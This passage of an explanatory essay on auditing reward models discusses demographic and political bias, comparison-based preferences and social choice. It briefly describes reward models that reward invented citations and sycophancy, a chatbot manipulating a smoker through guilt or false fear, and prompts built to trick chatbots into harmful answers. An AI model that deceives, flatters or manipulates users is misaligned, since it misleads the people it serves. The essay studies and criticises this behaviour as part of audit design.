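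Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If reading about it is worth −1 point to 80% of users and +10 points to the other 20%, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, yet four comparisons in five favour leaving the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. An auditor therefore has to find out separately how much an answer harms the people it fails.

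### Whose opinions reward models reward

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with people's opinions. One source of these opinions was OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle then converted the scores into shares that add up to one by extending the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two answers.

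Elle then measured how closely these shares matched each group's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores depended mostly on the reward model. For all respondents to PRISM, the collection of conversations on contentious topics, they ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The order of the groups varied less between reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. People from the American South, people with less formal education and people earning under $30,000 were among the best matched. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. In a separate test of stereotypes, all seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

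These rankings need some caution because they depend partly on the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores. Halving all the scores makes the shares more even without changing any preferences. A reward model with small gaps will therefore seem to match groups whose members disagree with each other, and to match badly with groups whose members mostly agree. This may partly explain why people with strong political views came out as poorly represented.

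Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding a short biography to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of the group, or including a survey question and answer that gave the person's background. The effects were statistically significant but small (0.06 to 0.15), and most reward models matched the target group better without the added text. A developer can't assume that naming a group in the prompt makes the scores represent that group. Most of the data date from late 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

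Replacing human raters with a language model still leaves some groups' judgements better represented than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with human content moderators. On three of its four datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30–50 from Oceania.

### Truth and political lean

A natural response is to reward only truth and leave opinions out. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false statements, covering science, encyclopedia facts, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the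 same topic.

In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data, but at most about 2% of any collection concerned politics, and they had removed those items before training. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the everyday facts, and a simple model that uses only short runs of words showed a similar lean on them. Style may therefore explain that case, but it didn't explain the other three. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, which could also have affected the result.

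Later studies have found the same leftward lean in language models, though they don't explain why training on facts would produce it. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice questionnaire and found a preference for left-leaning parties that was stronger in larger models. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.3 on conservative ones.

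*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. Fine-tuning a model on musical tastes associated with the political right raised its score on a test for hard-right views from 0.09 to 0.65. Language models evidently learn to associate seemingly unrelated things with political views, so a collection of plain facts might carry a political signal that a keyword search would miss. Nobody has shown that this happened in Fulay's experiment.

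Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, accepts that these models lean left but disputes that this is a fault. The paper argues that if one political side more often rejects the scientific consensus on climate or vaccines, an honest model will disagree with that side more often. It adds that training for harmlessness builds in concerns about harm and fairness that are closer to the left.

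The point about climate is sound, since giving a false claim equal weight would mislead people, but it doesn't explain a preference for one side's opinions about labour unions. Hagendorff also notes that developers' goals leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which many conservatives value, but developers chose those goals and could change them. Gaebler and colleagues have since shown that the lean is adjustable. When they raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones, all three of their models moved to the right, with little effect on how harmful the models' answers were.

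### Can an audit for deception avoid contested questions?

People who disagree about tax policy can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't invent a study about it. The norm against causing false beliefs for gain is about as widely shared as any, and an auditor can often apply it without taking a side in the policy dispute.

An auditor can use a question about raising the minimum wage to test whether a reward model favours fabrication, without deciding whether the wage should go up. The auditor writes two answers in favour of the rise, one honest and one that cites an invented study, with the same length and tone, and then writes two answers against it in the same way. If the invented study adds a point to the score on both sides, the reward model favours fabrication. If it adds a point only when the answer supports the rise, the reward model favours fabrication for that side.

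Gaebler and colleagues use a similar idea for sycophancy. Their grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, generates new answers, and checks whether the original answer differs from them in substance. This avoids the difficulty that Fein and colleagues had, since nobody needs to know whether the user was right. But the method needs access to the language model that wrote the answer, and it could wrongly penalise a model for changing its answer when the user's opinion came with good evidence.

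Every answer leaves things out, and people disagree about which omissions matter. Some readers may find an answer about the price of eggs evasive if it doesn't mention how farms keep hens, while others find it complete. Declining to answer is also contested. Coyne gives the example of who won the 2020 US election, which has a factual answer, although whether a chatbot should give that answer or decline is a political question. Auditors can establish that a denial of the result is false, but they need someone else to decide whether declining is acceptable.

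### Tact, fiction and persuasion for someone's own good

Tactful criticism of a poem can be entirely honest. Opening with the best line and suggesting two cuts gives the writer an accurate idea of the poem, whereas calling a weak poem moving does not. White lies told out of kindness are harder to judge. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, holds to a strict code but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. An auditor could reasonably consider what the reader will do with the answer. False praise for a birthday verse does little harm, but the same praise could lead someone to pay a printer for 500 copies. Gaebler and colleagues score excessive harshness and excessive softness as separate criteria, so one can't offset the other.

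Fiction contains false sentences that nobody is supposed to believe. A villain who lies in a story deceives the other characters, not the user who asked for the story. The same goes for a model that argues a case as devil's advocate. Problems arise when the user stops treating the exchange as fiction. If someone in a long role-play with an invented doctor asks whether they can really stop taking their tablets, a reply in character could do serious harm. Test pairs should therefore include sincere questions asked during role-play, with the answer that drops the character marked as better.

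Persuasion towards healthier behaviour is the most difficult of these cases, because the person may be glad of it later. Consider four things a chatbot might tell a smoker:

| What the chatbot tells the smoker | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Smoking roughly doubles the risk of a stroke | Gives a reason |
| You told me last week that you want to quit before your daughter's wedding | Gives a reason, with emotional force |
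| Your daughter will be ashamed of you at the wedding | Works through guilt, so probably manipulative |
| One more cigarette could kill you tonight | Creates a false belief about the risk, so deceptive if rewarded for it |

The last answer is misleading, even if its purpose is good. The third is more debatable. Some people would accept it if the smoker had asked the chatbot to be merciless, and others would say that nobody can usefully consent in advance to being made to feel guilty. The law is little help because the EU's ban applies only where significant harm is likely. The developer should state a position before the audit, and the auditor can report these pairs separately so that a dispute about them doesn't affect the results for plain falsehoods.

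### Several rewards, results by group and public principles

Coyne's main proposal is that developers collect separate judgements of accuracy, offensiveness and style, from people chosen to suit each, instead of asking one set of raters for one overall judgement. Gaebler and colleagues divide the judgement much further. They turned Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them, each with its own weight, to build a reward. Inspecting the weights revealed an incentive for sycophancy, and models trained with a penalty on sycophancy were much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

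This makes the reward easier to audit but doesn't determine what the weights should be. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the choice of priorities to others. Coyne suggests asking who has the standing to settle conflicts between values, which is sensible but returns us to the question of whose norms to use. As the example of the bank's chatbot showed, the choice can't be left to engineers as a technical detail.

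Another proposal is to report disagreement between raters instead of averaging their judgements. If the developer knows who the raters were, the auditor can report results for each group. If not, a reward model can still estimate a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the hh-rlhf dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. When the researchers scored answers by the low end of the estimated range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

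Judging an answer by the low end of its scores protects people who would object strongly, which is useful when the objection is to dangerous advice. But it also gives a small group something close to a veto. If a few raters hate any criticism of their writing, honest feedback will score badly on this measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Reporting by group raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to choose the groups, and people who share an income bracket may have little else in common.

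Principles drawn from public input address more directly who decides. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained a model on such principles. The model showed less bias than a baseline on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse. People may well prefer that, but an auditor would want to check whether the reframing leaves out something the user needs to know.

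OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the company's specification. OpenAI changed the specification in response to some of the disagreements, but it remained the company's own document. People also agree more easily on general principles than on particular cases. Most people would endorse both honesty and kindness, but the raters in the poem example could all endorse both and still disagree about which answer is best.

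A larger or fairer survey would not produce a neutral way to combine the answers. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two impossibility theorems to RLHF. One, by the economist Amartya Sen, shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give even two people the final say over their own private matters. The organisers have to choose which requirement to give up, and should tell the auditor which one they chose.
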